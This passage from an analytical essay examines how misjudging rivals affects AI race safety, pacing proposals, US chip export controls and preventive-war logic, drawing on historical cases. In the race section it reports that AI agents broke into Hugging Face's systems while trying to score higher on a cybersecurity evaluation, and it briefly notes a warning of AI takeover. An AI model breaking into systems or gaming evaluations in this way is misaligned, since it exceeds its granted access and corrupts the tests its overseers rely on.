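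Sarah Kreps, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues for a quick and fairly open race. If the race is now decisive, these models complicate that argument, because they predict the least care in an open race between close rivals near the finish. Kreps could still be right about war, since the models are about accidents.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with historical cases. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without setting off a race. By contrast, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly, and the United States hurried its delayed satellite programme and reached orbit four months later. These cases show how fast states competed but give little evidence of how many precautions they dropped.

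Their example of a risky race under secrecy is the American build-up during the missile gap. The United States had overestimated the Soviet arsenal, whereas the states in their model are uncertain about their rivals but not biased. The case therefore supports a simpler point they make in passing, that overestimating a rival can lead a state to put too much into performance and too little into safety.

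### When caution depends on the rival's caution

A state also has to guess how fast its rival intends to go. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes two countries that each choose between a careful pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to build AGI receives a benefit A and the other a smaller benefit B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. A careful country facing an accelerating one comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

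A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected benefit, before paying the cost. If this gain is greater than c, both countries accelerate whatever they expect the other to do, even though both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title, and a better estimate of the rival's plans would not change either country's choice. If c is greater, each country prefers to be careful unless it expects the other to accelerate, in which case it accelerates too.

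Estimates matter a great deal in the second situation. Suppose, with figures that are not in the RAND report, that A is 100, B is 20, x is one quarter and c is 30. The payoffs to one country are then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 60 | 10 |
| Country accelerates | 50 | 30 |

The country expects to do better by accelerating if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. If the rival is careful but the country puts that chance at one half, the country accelerates and creates a risk of catastrophe. If the country instead stays careful because it underestimates the chance that its rival is racing, it lowers its own payoff by 20. But this does not add to the risk of catastrophe in this model, because the rival has already created that risk. Overestimating a rival's haste is therefore more dangerous for everyone else.

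Abraham and colleagues do not analyse such mistakes, because they assume that both countries have the same information and see the benefits and risks in the same way. They also treat the countries as equals, so neither has a lead that would give it room to slow down. In a version of their model with many rounds, they find that cooperation is harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive in the next round, because the countries then have less to gain from continuing to cooperate. If both countries overestimated how close AGI was, they might give up on cooperation too early.

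Miles Brundage argues in his contribution to Kreps and colleagues that competition is already leading AI companies to cut corners. He expects the consequences to grow with the technology, from flawed consumer products to catastrophic security failures. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and say publicly that it is making an adjustment. If it overestimates a competitor's model or underestimates the competitor's safeguards, it could lower its own standards for no good reason.

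In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused its own training, and that Sam Altman said companies might have to pace AI development. The break-in shows what an accident might look like, but not that competition caused it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* provide better evidence of competitive pressure. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

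### How long a delay a leader can afford

By autumn 2026, companies were arguing about how much of their lead to give up for safety. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown need not end the United States' lead. Leavy (2026) took the opposite view in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

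On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where, he says, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

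If a six-week delay shortened Anthropic's lead by six weeks, the company would lose almost half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. It would lose about a quarter of a six-month lead over China, or about an eighth of a twelve-month one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the nearest rival matters, so how much Anthropic can slow down alone depends mainly on its lead over OpenAI and Google. The lead over China sets the limit only if the American companies slow down together, which is one of the steps Amodei proposed in September.

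But a six-week delay may shorten Anthropic's lead by much less than six weeks, because its other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He expects more from another of Amodei's measures, a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model for research on improving AI. Anthropic has promised to try 14 days, and Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90.

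*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates the effect of waiting periods, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The two sets of forecasts are therefore not independent, and they concern delays to different milestones.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | No forecast |
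| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones, for a period of 60–90 days | 126 days to superintelligence |

If these forecasts are roughly right, an American company could badly misjudge China's progress and still be ahead after the six-week delay. Even a lead of a few weeks would be enough for a delay of two or three days. The estimate matters much more for the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, which is longer than the lead he describes. The United States could slow down that much and stay ahead only if China slowed down too. American companies might slow China somewhat just by slowing themselves, since Chinese developers that learn from American models would have less to learn from.

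In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development and seek an agreement with China. If China refused, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing, which is what the leader does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The United States would then go faster than necessary if it overestimated China, and could lose the race if it underestimated China.

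Other critics care less about the size of the lead. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day waiting period to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause and warned that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. If the danger is that great, winning the race is worth little, and a better estimate of the rival would not change what a company should do.

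A delay can persuade a rival to slow down only if the rival believes the delay is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Chinese officials could easily suspect the same. Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies might help, but the officials would also have to trust the evaluators.

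### From an accident to a war

Formal models of AI races do not always separate accidents from war. Emery-Xu and colleagues deliberately leave out the risk that a state will attack to stop its rival's programme, and focus on disasters caused by the technology itself. Abraham and colleagues include both dangers in their cost c, along with the misuse of AI to make weapons. A finding that overestimating a rival makes states less careful therefore does not show that it makes war more likely.

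An accident could still start a war. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network without orders, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, especially if it overestimated how well American developers controlled their systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes a White House step to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help the two governments tell an accident from an attack.

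Fear of accidents can also give rivals a reason to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, starts with a game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. Adding the possibility of powerful new weapons and pre-emptive strikes makes the contest less stable. Cooperation can become possible when the game also includes the growing risk of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. Leaders who underestimated those shared dangers could miss the chance to cooperate even if they judged each other's AI correctly.

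## How estimates of a rival feed export controls

A government that wants a longer lead can slow its rival down instead of speeding up its own work. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow Chinese AI by restricting sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and China has responded by restricting minerals that American manufacturers need. American officials have sometimes tightened the controls when they thought China was far behind, or relaxed them when they thought it was close. This is the opposite of what we would expect if one common explanation were right, that Washington overestimates China's AI, restricts trade out of fear and provokes China to retaliate.

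### The first controls

Three weeks before the first controls, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. In advanced chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

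This goal made estimates of China less important. Suppose the old policy was to stay two generations ahead and the true lead was three. An official would then tighten the controls only after overestimating China and concluding that the lead had fallen below two. Under the new policy, the official would want tighter controls whether the lead was one generation or five.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the decision a landmark in US-China relations. The controls also covered chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which included almost all advanced chips.

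According to Chow, few people in Washington thought China had caught up, and some experts put it years behind. Sullivan was more concerned about China's ambitions, and described it as determined to overtake the United States and willing to spend almost without limit. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's military activity had also made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan seem more real to American officials, according to the NZ Herald.

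The controls depended on a low estimate of China's chipmakers, because they would have achieved little if Chinese companies could make equally good chips. The Center for New American Security's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) says the controls were meant to freeze China's advanced chip production. An official who overestimated that production might have thought the controls were pointless.

### Surprises and loopholes

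Nvidia soon designed slower chips for China that stayed just within the limits. In August 2023, the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a more advanced chip than many American officials had expected China to make under the controls. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told Congress that she was upset but had no evidence China could make such chips in large numbers.

Her department had been preparing new rules before the phone appeared, so its tightening of the controls in October 2023 may not have been a response to an exposed underestimate, though it looks like one. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives the official reason as closing loopholes in the 2022 controls, and Nvidia's slower chips were an obvious loophole.

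In December 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further, with new export controls intended to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). That month Raimondo told The Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was a "fool's errand" and that investment at home mattered more. She apparently thought the controls were worth having even if they could not stop China.

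In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to much of the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would cancel the rule, two days before most of it was due to take effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), a collection of its announcements, lists two reasons for cancelling, neither of which depended on how advanced China was: the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries.

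DeepSeek released R1 five days after the Biden administration issued that rule. In April, the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Surprise at R1 may have contributed to the decision. But the government told Nvidia it was worried that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers, and it allowed sales again in July.

### Why Chinese progress became a reason to sell

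In one week in June 2025, three well-informed people gave very different impressions of China's position. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said China was perhaps three to six months behind. The White House then clarified that he meant AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily that the United States exaggerated his company's achievements. Ren had a reason to play down Huawei's strength, since a stronger Huawei might face more restrictions. Nvidia had a reason to play it up, because it could then argue that a ban would only hand its Chinese customers to Huawei.

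Sacks agreed with that argument. If China could soon make good chips anyway, a ban would cost American companies their sales and give Huawei the money to improve. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said in July that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would receive 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Bloomberg reported that White House officials had concluded Huawei could make a few million AI chips in 2026, at least ten times Kessler's figure for 2025. Several outside analysts expected far fewer, partly because Huawei was short of memory chips. If the analysts were right, Washington relaxed its controls partly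 because it had overestimated Huawei.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* set out the details in January 2026. BIS would consider each application separately instead of presuming it should refuse. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and sales could not delay orders from American customers. For each product, a company could ship to China at most half as many units as it had shipped to customers in the United States.

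BIS said the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. But the limit on sales applies only to American chips. If a company shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could sell up to 500,000 to China, no matter how many chips Huawei made. The limit could not by itself keep China behind, so officials still needed a good estimate of Huawei's production.

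Other politicians treated Chinese progress as a reason for tighter controls. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in June 2026 that the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. Two days later, at an event on export controls, Senator Jim Banks said the United States must not lose the race to its "biggest adversary".

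A low estimate of China's AI can also support arguments for or against export controls. A supporter could take Ahmed's forecast of a nine-month Chinese lag as proof that the controls worked, while an opponent could argue that a rival so far behind did not need restraining.

### Renting chips abroad

On 16 November 2026 BIS also restricted China's ability to rent American chips remotely in other countries. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, explains that overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must now identify who uses their chips. Exporters also face extra licensing requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Bessent's department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

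The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. If Megaspeed did divert them, anyone who estimated China's computing power from legal sales would have underestimated it. Discovering such an underestimate gives officials a good reason to tighten controls, because it shows them where the controls are failing.

But the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to restrict remote access. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on sales to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the US government had reason to act earlier but held back for diplomatic reasons.

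### China's answers

China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in August 2023. It went further over the next two years:

| Chinese measure | American action shortly before | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, December 2024 | New chip controls one day earlier | Paused until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
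| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | Higher tariffs on Chinese goods | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths and some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, October 2025 | Extension of export restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms | Paused until 10 January 2027 |

The seven rare earths that China restricted include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in magnets for electric cars and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China imposed these restrictions, its most lasting countermeasure, in response to tariffs, so even a perfect American estimate of Chinese AI might not have prevented them.

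The two countries came closest to a spiral in October 2025. A new US ownership rule would have restricted many more Chinese companies. Ten days after it came out, China announced its widest rare-earth controls, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China paused its October controls for a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused the ownership rule for the same period.

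China again showed restraint after the remote-access rule of November 2026. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. But a week later, after another meeting between Trump and Xi, China extended its pause of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese researcher who saw this as a sign of goodwill. The extension was short, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes a similar two-month pause on the rare-earth controls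 while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal.

### From trade restrictions to war

Neither government has treated these restrictions as a reason to fight, but the restrictions could make war more likely. If China cut off minerals used in missiles during a crisis, Washington might take it as preparation for an attack. China might also believe that the United States intends to exclude it from advanced AI permanently. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that states that depend on trade are more likely to fight when they expect to lose it. If Beijing expected permanent exclusion, the more it overestimated American AI, the more dangerous an American lead would look.

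Taiwan's role in chipmaking makes this fear more dangerous. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's best chips, and in the early 2020s Taiwan made roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. While China could buy them, a war that destroyed the factories would have cut off supply to both China and the United States. Export controls weaken this reason for restraint because China already cannot legally get the best chips. The technology analyst Ben Thompson warned in 2025 that cutting China off from TSMC might leave it with less to lose from destroying the company's factories. Beijing might even consider destroying them worthwhile if it believed the chips were about to give the United States a decisive advantage.

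That danger depends on China valuing advanced AI more than the rest of its economy. Chinese manufacturers still buy many less advanced chips from Taiwan, and a war would interrupt much of China's other trade. China's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than TSMC, so chip controls might affect when Beijing used force, or what it attacked, without being the main reason for a war.

### The oil embargo of 1941

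Japan is the usual example of the danger of cutting off a rival. It bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets. Officials then refused to release any of the money for oil, which amounted to an embargo. Britain and the Dutch government in exile, whose colony in the East Indies had large oilfields, imposed similar restrictions. Japan's naval leaders thought they had enough oil for about two years, or less if they went to war. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of South-East Asia.

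Japan's attack is strong evidence that trade restrictions can lead to war, but the United States imposed its restrictions in response to a real military advance, not because it overestimated Japan. If anything, American officials underestimated Japan's willingness to fight. Dean Acheson, who helped run the asset freeze, thought no rational Japanese leader would attack the United States.

Chip controls also put much less time pressure on China. Japan's navy burned its oil, so commanders could calculate roughly when their ships would have to stop, whereas chips keep working for years after a ban. China can also make its own chips and can still obtain or rent American ones in various ways. It therefore falls behind gradually and has no date by which it must fight.

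Japan could hope to get oil by conquest, since it could pump from a captured field. An invader would have more trouble running TSMC's factories, which need foreign machines, materials and software. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate. China can also retaliate without fighting, for example by withholding rare earths from the United States, whereas Japan had nothing comparable to withhold. China and the United States also both have nuclear weapons now.

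The chip controls look more provocative than the oil embargo on Japan in one respect. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw its troops from China and Indochina, so Japan knew what it would have to do to get its oil back. Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead came with no such condition for Beijing. But the sale of H200s shows that the controls are negotiable, which may matter more to Beijing than Sullivan's 2022 speech.

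### Could the controls keep the peace?

Supporters of the controls, including Dario Amodei, argue that a longer American lead would give companies time to make AI safer. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so a longer lead helps if enmity stays the same. But the controls may also make the two countries more hostile. As a hypothetical example, if controls increased the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the safety level would stay at 0.5.

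Controls could also lower the risk of war by giving leaders an alternative to force. A president who feared Chinese AI and had no way to restrict chips might be more willing to sabotage a data centre, and Beijing can negotiate over a licence more easily than over an attack. But Roosevelt also chose economic pressure over war in 1941, and Japan attacked the United States that December. Whether controls replace an attack or lead to one depends partly on whether the rival can tolerate them.

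### Misjudgement or deliberate policy?

Accurate estimates would probably have led to most of the American restrictions anyway. The goal set in 2022 was to widen the lead, whatever its current size, and the rules of October 2023 and November 2026 closed real loopholes. The restriction on H20 sales after R1, which lasted three months, is the step most likely to have been based on a misjudgement. A high estimate of Huawei, which may have been an overestimate, made it easier to sell H200s to China. Officials' private estimates may support a different conclusion, since their public statements often served to defend a decision.

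The United States may have made larger errors about things other than China's AI. If a lead in AI matters less in war than Sullivan assumed, the United States will have accepted years of retaliation for a smaller benefit than it expected. It may also have underestimated how much economic pressure China could apply. Washington suspended its ownership rule about six weeks after issuing it, which suggests that it had not expected such a strong Chinese response over rare earths.

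## When an estimate becomes a reason to attack

Export controls slow a rival gradually, while a preventive attack might stop it at once. Such an attack can happen even if neither side is overconfident and both agree on who would win a war today and who would win one in five years.

### Why a declining state might fight

Fearon calls this a commitment problem. A rising state would rather promise its rival generous terms than face a war now, but no higher authority can make it keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining state knows this, so it may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. It may do so even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack later, because in Fearon's account it fears the peace terms it would have to accept.

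Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be to make a state attack. Suppose states A and B divide an income of $100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. If B fights now, it has a 50 percent chance of winning $80 a year, worth $40 a year on average. If B waits and A's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, A can insist on $72 a year (90 percent of $80), which leaves B with $28. B does better by fighting now. Even if A offered B the whole $100 this year, that would not make up for losing $12 a year afterward. If A's chance rises only to 70 percent, A can insist on $56, B keeps $44, and B prefers to wait.

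In general, if A's chance of winning will rise by Δ and war destroys a share d of the income, a patient B fights when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. If war destroys a fifth of the income, A's chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points for B to fight. The rise also has to be quick, because if power shifts only a little each year, A can compensate B each year.

B has to act on a forecast of that rise. If B expects A's chance to reach 90 percent when it will reach only 70, B starts a war it would have done better to avoid. If the true figure is 90 and B expects 70, B waits and later has to accept poor peace terms. Underestimating a rival's present strength can cause a war by making victory look easy, but underestimating its future growth removes a reason to fight.

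The same arithmetic applies to pre-emptive attack. If striking first instead of second improves a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, one side or the other will gain by attacking, however the income is divided. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such a large first-strike advantage. Even in July 1914, when many leaders believed in the advantage of striking first, they worried about it only late in the crisis. He thinks preventive motives are more common.

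Accurate information does not always prevent war. Powell points out that during 1939 Britain became surer of what Hitler wanted, and that this made it more willing to fight because it learned that it could not satisfy him. If a rival is about to become far stronger, a more accurate estimate may prompt an attack that an underestimate would have prevented.

### Expected dates and hidden programmes

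In Powell's model, states know exactly when power will shift. In *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012), a rival has only some chance of acquiring a new weapon in each period. A state with a monopoly on the weapon has a reason to attack if the expected shift in power, which is that chance multiplied by the size of the shift, is large compared with the losses from war. Because the state acts on an expectation, it may attack to prevent a shift that would never have happened, or wait and be overtaken.

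American estimates placed the first Soviet bomb later than it came, which may have restrained Washington in this way. Bas and Coe add that the estimates gave Washington a reason to delay preparing for war, but concede that they cannot tell from their model whether this mattered.

They also argue that preventive war is unlikely while nobody knows what the next technology will do, because most new technologies change the balance of power only modestly. *Peaceful Uncertainty* makes the related point that models predict too much war if they assume states can foresee shifts in power. Uncertainty about AI's military effects could therefore restrain governments, unless they replace it with a confident forecast of a decisive advantage.

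*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that if a state can see its rival decide to arm, the threat of a preventive attack deters the rival and prevents war. If the rival can arm in secret, it may try to finish the weapon before the state can respond. The state knows this and may attack on suspicion, because a rival that never had to fear an attack would always arm. Some of the rivals attacked will therefore not have been arming. Debs and Monteiro find that this mistake is more likely when preventive war works well, since an effective attack is tempting even on weak evidence.

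Bas and Coe model such a programme over time in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). The programme must pass through an early stage and a late one, and the observer only sometimes learns which one it is in. The observer prefers to wait until the weapon seems close, because war is costly and the programme may stall. But the observer grows more suspicious even when it learns nothing. Suppose an early programme has a 20 percent chance each year of reaching the late stage, and a late one has a 10 percent chance each year of producing a weapon. By their formula, an observer who hears nothing puts the chance that the programme is in the late stage at 18 percent after one year, 32 percent after two and 52 percent after four.

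If the observer then attacks a programme that is still at the early stage, Bas and Coe call it a mistaken war. Better monitoring makes such wars rarer, but it can make war more likely overall because the observer detects more programmes that really are close to success. In other work, Bas and Coe find that believing the rival is close can lead to a deal instead of an attack. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems nearly finished, but a late deal has to be more generous, which gives the rival a reason to refuse an early one.

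### A threshold for attack

A simplified rule shows which estimates matter. Let q be the probability a government assigns to its rival being about to gain a decisive advantage, s the chance that a strike would stop the rival, L the loss if the rival succeeds, and C the loss from attacking. A strike prevents L only if the threat is real and the strike works, so its expected benefit is q × s × L. The government attacks if this is greater than C. With hypothetical values of 100 for L, 20 for C and 0.8 for s, it attacks when q is above 0.25.

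| Situation | True q | Believed q | s | C | Expected benefit, as the government sees it | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20 | 32 | Yes, by mistake |
| Underestimate | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 20 | 8 | No, a missed threat |
| Underestimate exposed, strike unlikely to work | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 20 | 18 | No |
| Underestimate exposed, strike may still work | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 20 | 45 | Yes |
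| Rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons | Any | Up to 1 | 0.8 | 90 | At most 80 | No |

The mistaken attack and the missed threat are equally bad for the government, but only the mistaken attack, which comes from an overestimate, starts a war. That attack brings a benefit of 8 and does the government 20 in harm. Missing the threat means passing up a strike that would have brought a benefit of 32 and done 20 in harm. Either error leaves the government 12 worse off than the right choice would have.

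A government that discovers it has underestimated its rival can also attack, if a strike still has a fair chance of working. With the true value of 0.4 and a strike that was 80 percent likely to succeed, an accurately informed government would have attacked earlier, so the underestimate did not add a war. It adds one only if the government would have used the lost time for something other than an attack, such as building a defence or negotiating a deal.

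Once nuclear retaliation raises C to 90, even certainty about the rival's progress does not justify an attack, because a strike that works four times in five is worth at most 80. But a government could still attack if it misjudges L or C. If it overestimates what the rival could do with its advantage and puts L at 200, it will attack when q is above 0.56. If it underestimates the rival's ability to retaliate, it may think C is still 20. The most dangerous combination is therefore to overestimate the rival's future power while underestimating its current ability to retaliate.

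The rule compares attacking now with never attacking, which exaggerates the case for war. Suppose a government believes q is 0.4 but sees only a 5 percent chance that the rival will succeed in the next year. If a strike would work just as well a year from now, waiting carries an expected loss of 4 (0.05 × 0.8 × 100), while attacking loses 20 immediately. The government would do better to wait and keep watching. An estimate that puts the rival's success too early is therefore more dangerous than one that exaggerates its eventual chances by the same amount.

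### Before and after the weapon exists

Overestimating an unfinished programme encourages an attack because it raises q without changing the other terms much. A rival with a finished weapon can hide it, which lowers s, and retaliate with it, which raises C. Overestimating a finished arsenal therefore makes an attack look hopeless. In Bas and Coe's 2016 model, the two states never go to war once the rival has nuclear weapons, and the other state makes concessions instead.

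Attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes are not rare. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials, some during wars already under way. Many of the programmes were officially peaceful and under international inspection.

The United States treated Iraq and North Korea differently in 2003, as this argument would predict. By Bas and Coe's reading, American intelligence had concluded by 2001 that North Korea already had nuclear weapons. Washington negotiated with North Korea and invaded Iraq, which it thought was still trying to build them. But North Korea could also shell Seoul with ordinary artillery, so attacking it would have been very dangerous even if it had no nuclear weapons.

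A finished weapon deters only if the attacker fears it enough. The United States believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and invaded anyway, with its troops carrying protective suits.

With AI, the change from unfinished to finished could be abrupt. A data centre is a fixed target while it trains a model, but afterwards the developer can copy the model to other sites within hours. Under MAIM, states would threaten sabotage before that point. Unlike a bomb, a copied model does not by itself give its owner a way to retaliate. A rival that overestimates a finished AI system might therefore believe it is too late to strike, yet not fear retaliation if it did.

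### China in 1964

As Burr recounts, President Kennedy worried enough about a nuclear-armed China to support contingency planning for a preventive attack. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow sounded out Khrushchev, who showed no interest, about acting against the Chinese programme. American analysts had just concluded from new photographs that the programme was more ambitious than they had thought, according to the Office of the Historian's *Communist China’s Advanced Weapons Program* (1963).

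A planning paper published by the National Security Archive underestimated how soon China would be able to enrich uranium. It expected the enrichment plant at Lanzhou to start production in 1966 at the earliest, and more probably in 1968, 1969 or later, but the plant was making weapons-grade uranium by 1964.

In August 1964, the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) assessed a probable test site in western China. The intelligence agencies thought the site could be ready within two months, but they did not know China had enriched uranium, so they did not expect a test before the end of the year. Allen Whiting, a State Department analyst, disagreed. He did not believe China would have built a 325-foot tower at the site unless a test was near. The National Security Archive reports that he guessed 1 October. China tested its first bomb, which used uranium,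 on 16 October.

A month earlier, President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers had tentatively decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone but agreed to explore joint action with the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote in his record of the meeting that they would rather let China test a bomb than start such an attack at that time. Underestimating China's speed probably made little difference to their decision, because they had already considered what they would do if a test came.

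They held back more because they thought the bomb would do little for China. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, of the State Department's Policy Planning Council, had concluded that a Chinese nuclear capability was not important enough to justify great political costs or high military risks. He also warned that a strike could miss important facilities. In the rule's terms, he put q high, because he expected China to get the bomb, but he thought L and s were low and C was high. Rostow sent the paper to Bundy and described it as the broad consensus of officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA (Rostow 1964, *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*).

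The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives Johnson's paper much of the credit for averting an attack. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the paper favourably, and a member of the National Security Council's staff told Bundy, who had favoured preventive action, that there would be less reason to strike if Johnson was right. But military planning continued, and there is no record that the president was about to order an attack, so the evidence does not establish that the study prevented a nuclear war.

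Johnson's judgement held up well. China pledged on the day of the test never to use nuclear weapons first, and it kept a small arsenal for decades. If American officials had believed the bomb would let China dominate Asia, they might have treated the same intelligence about Lanzhou and the test site as a reason to attack.

China still risked being attacked after its first nuclear test. In 1969, after border clashes, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear facilities. They did not, but China's few bombs and missiles had evidently not stopped them from considering it.

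### Iraq from an underestimate to an overestimate

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that it feared would produce material for a nuclear bomb. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear weapons capability without a firm commitment, and that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret programme. If so, the strike made the problem worse, a possibility that the simple rule does not allow for.

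Western intelligence agencies missed much of Iraq's new nuclear programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts generally thought Iraq would need until the second half of the 1990s to build a bomb. After the war, international inspectors found a large effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets, a method that American analysts had thought obsolete. Estimates of how far Iraq had been from a bomb ranged from about a year to several years.

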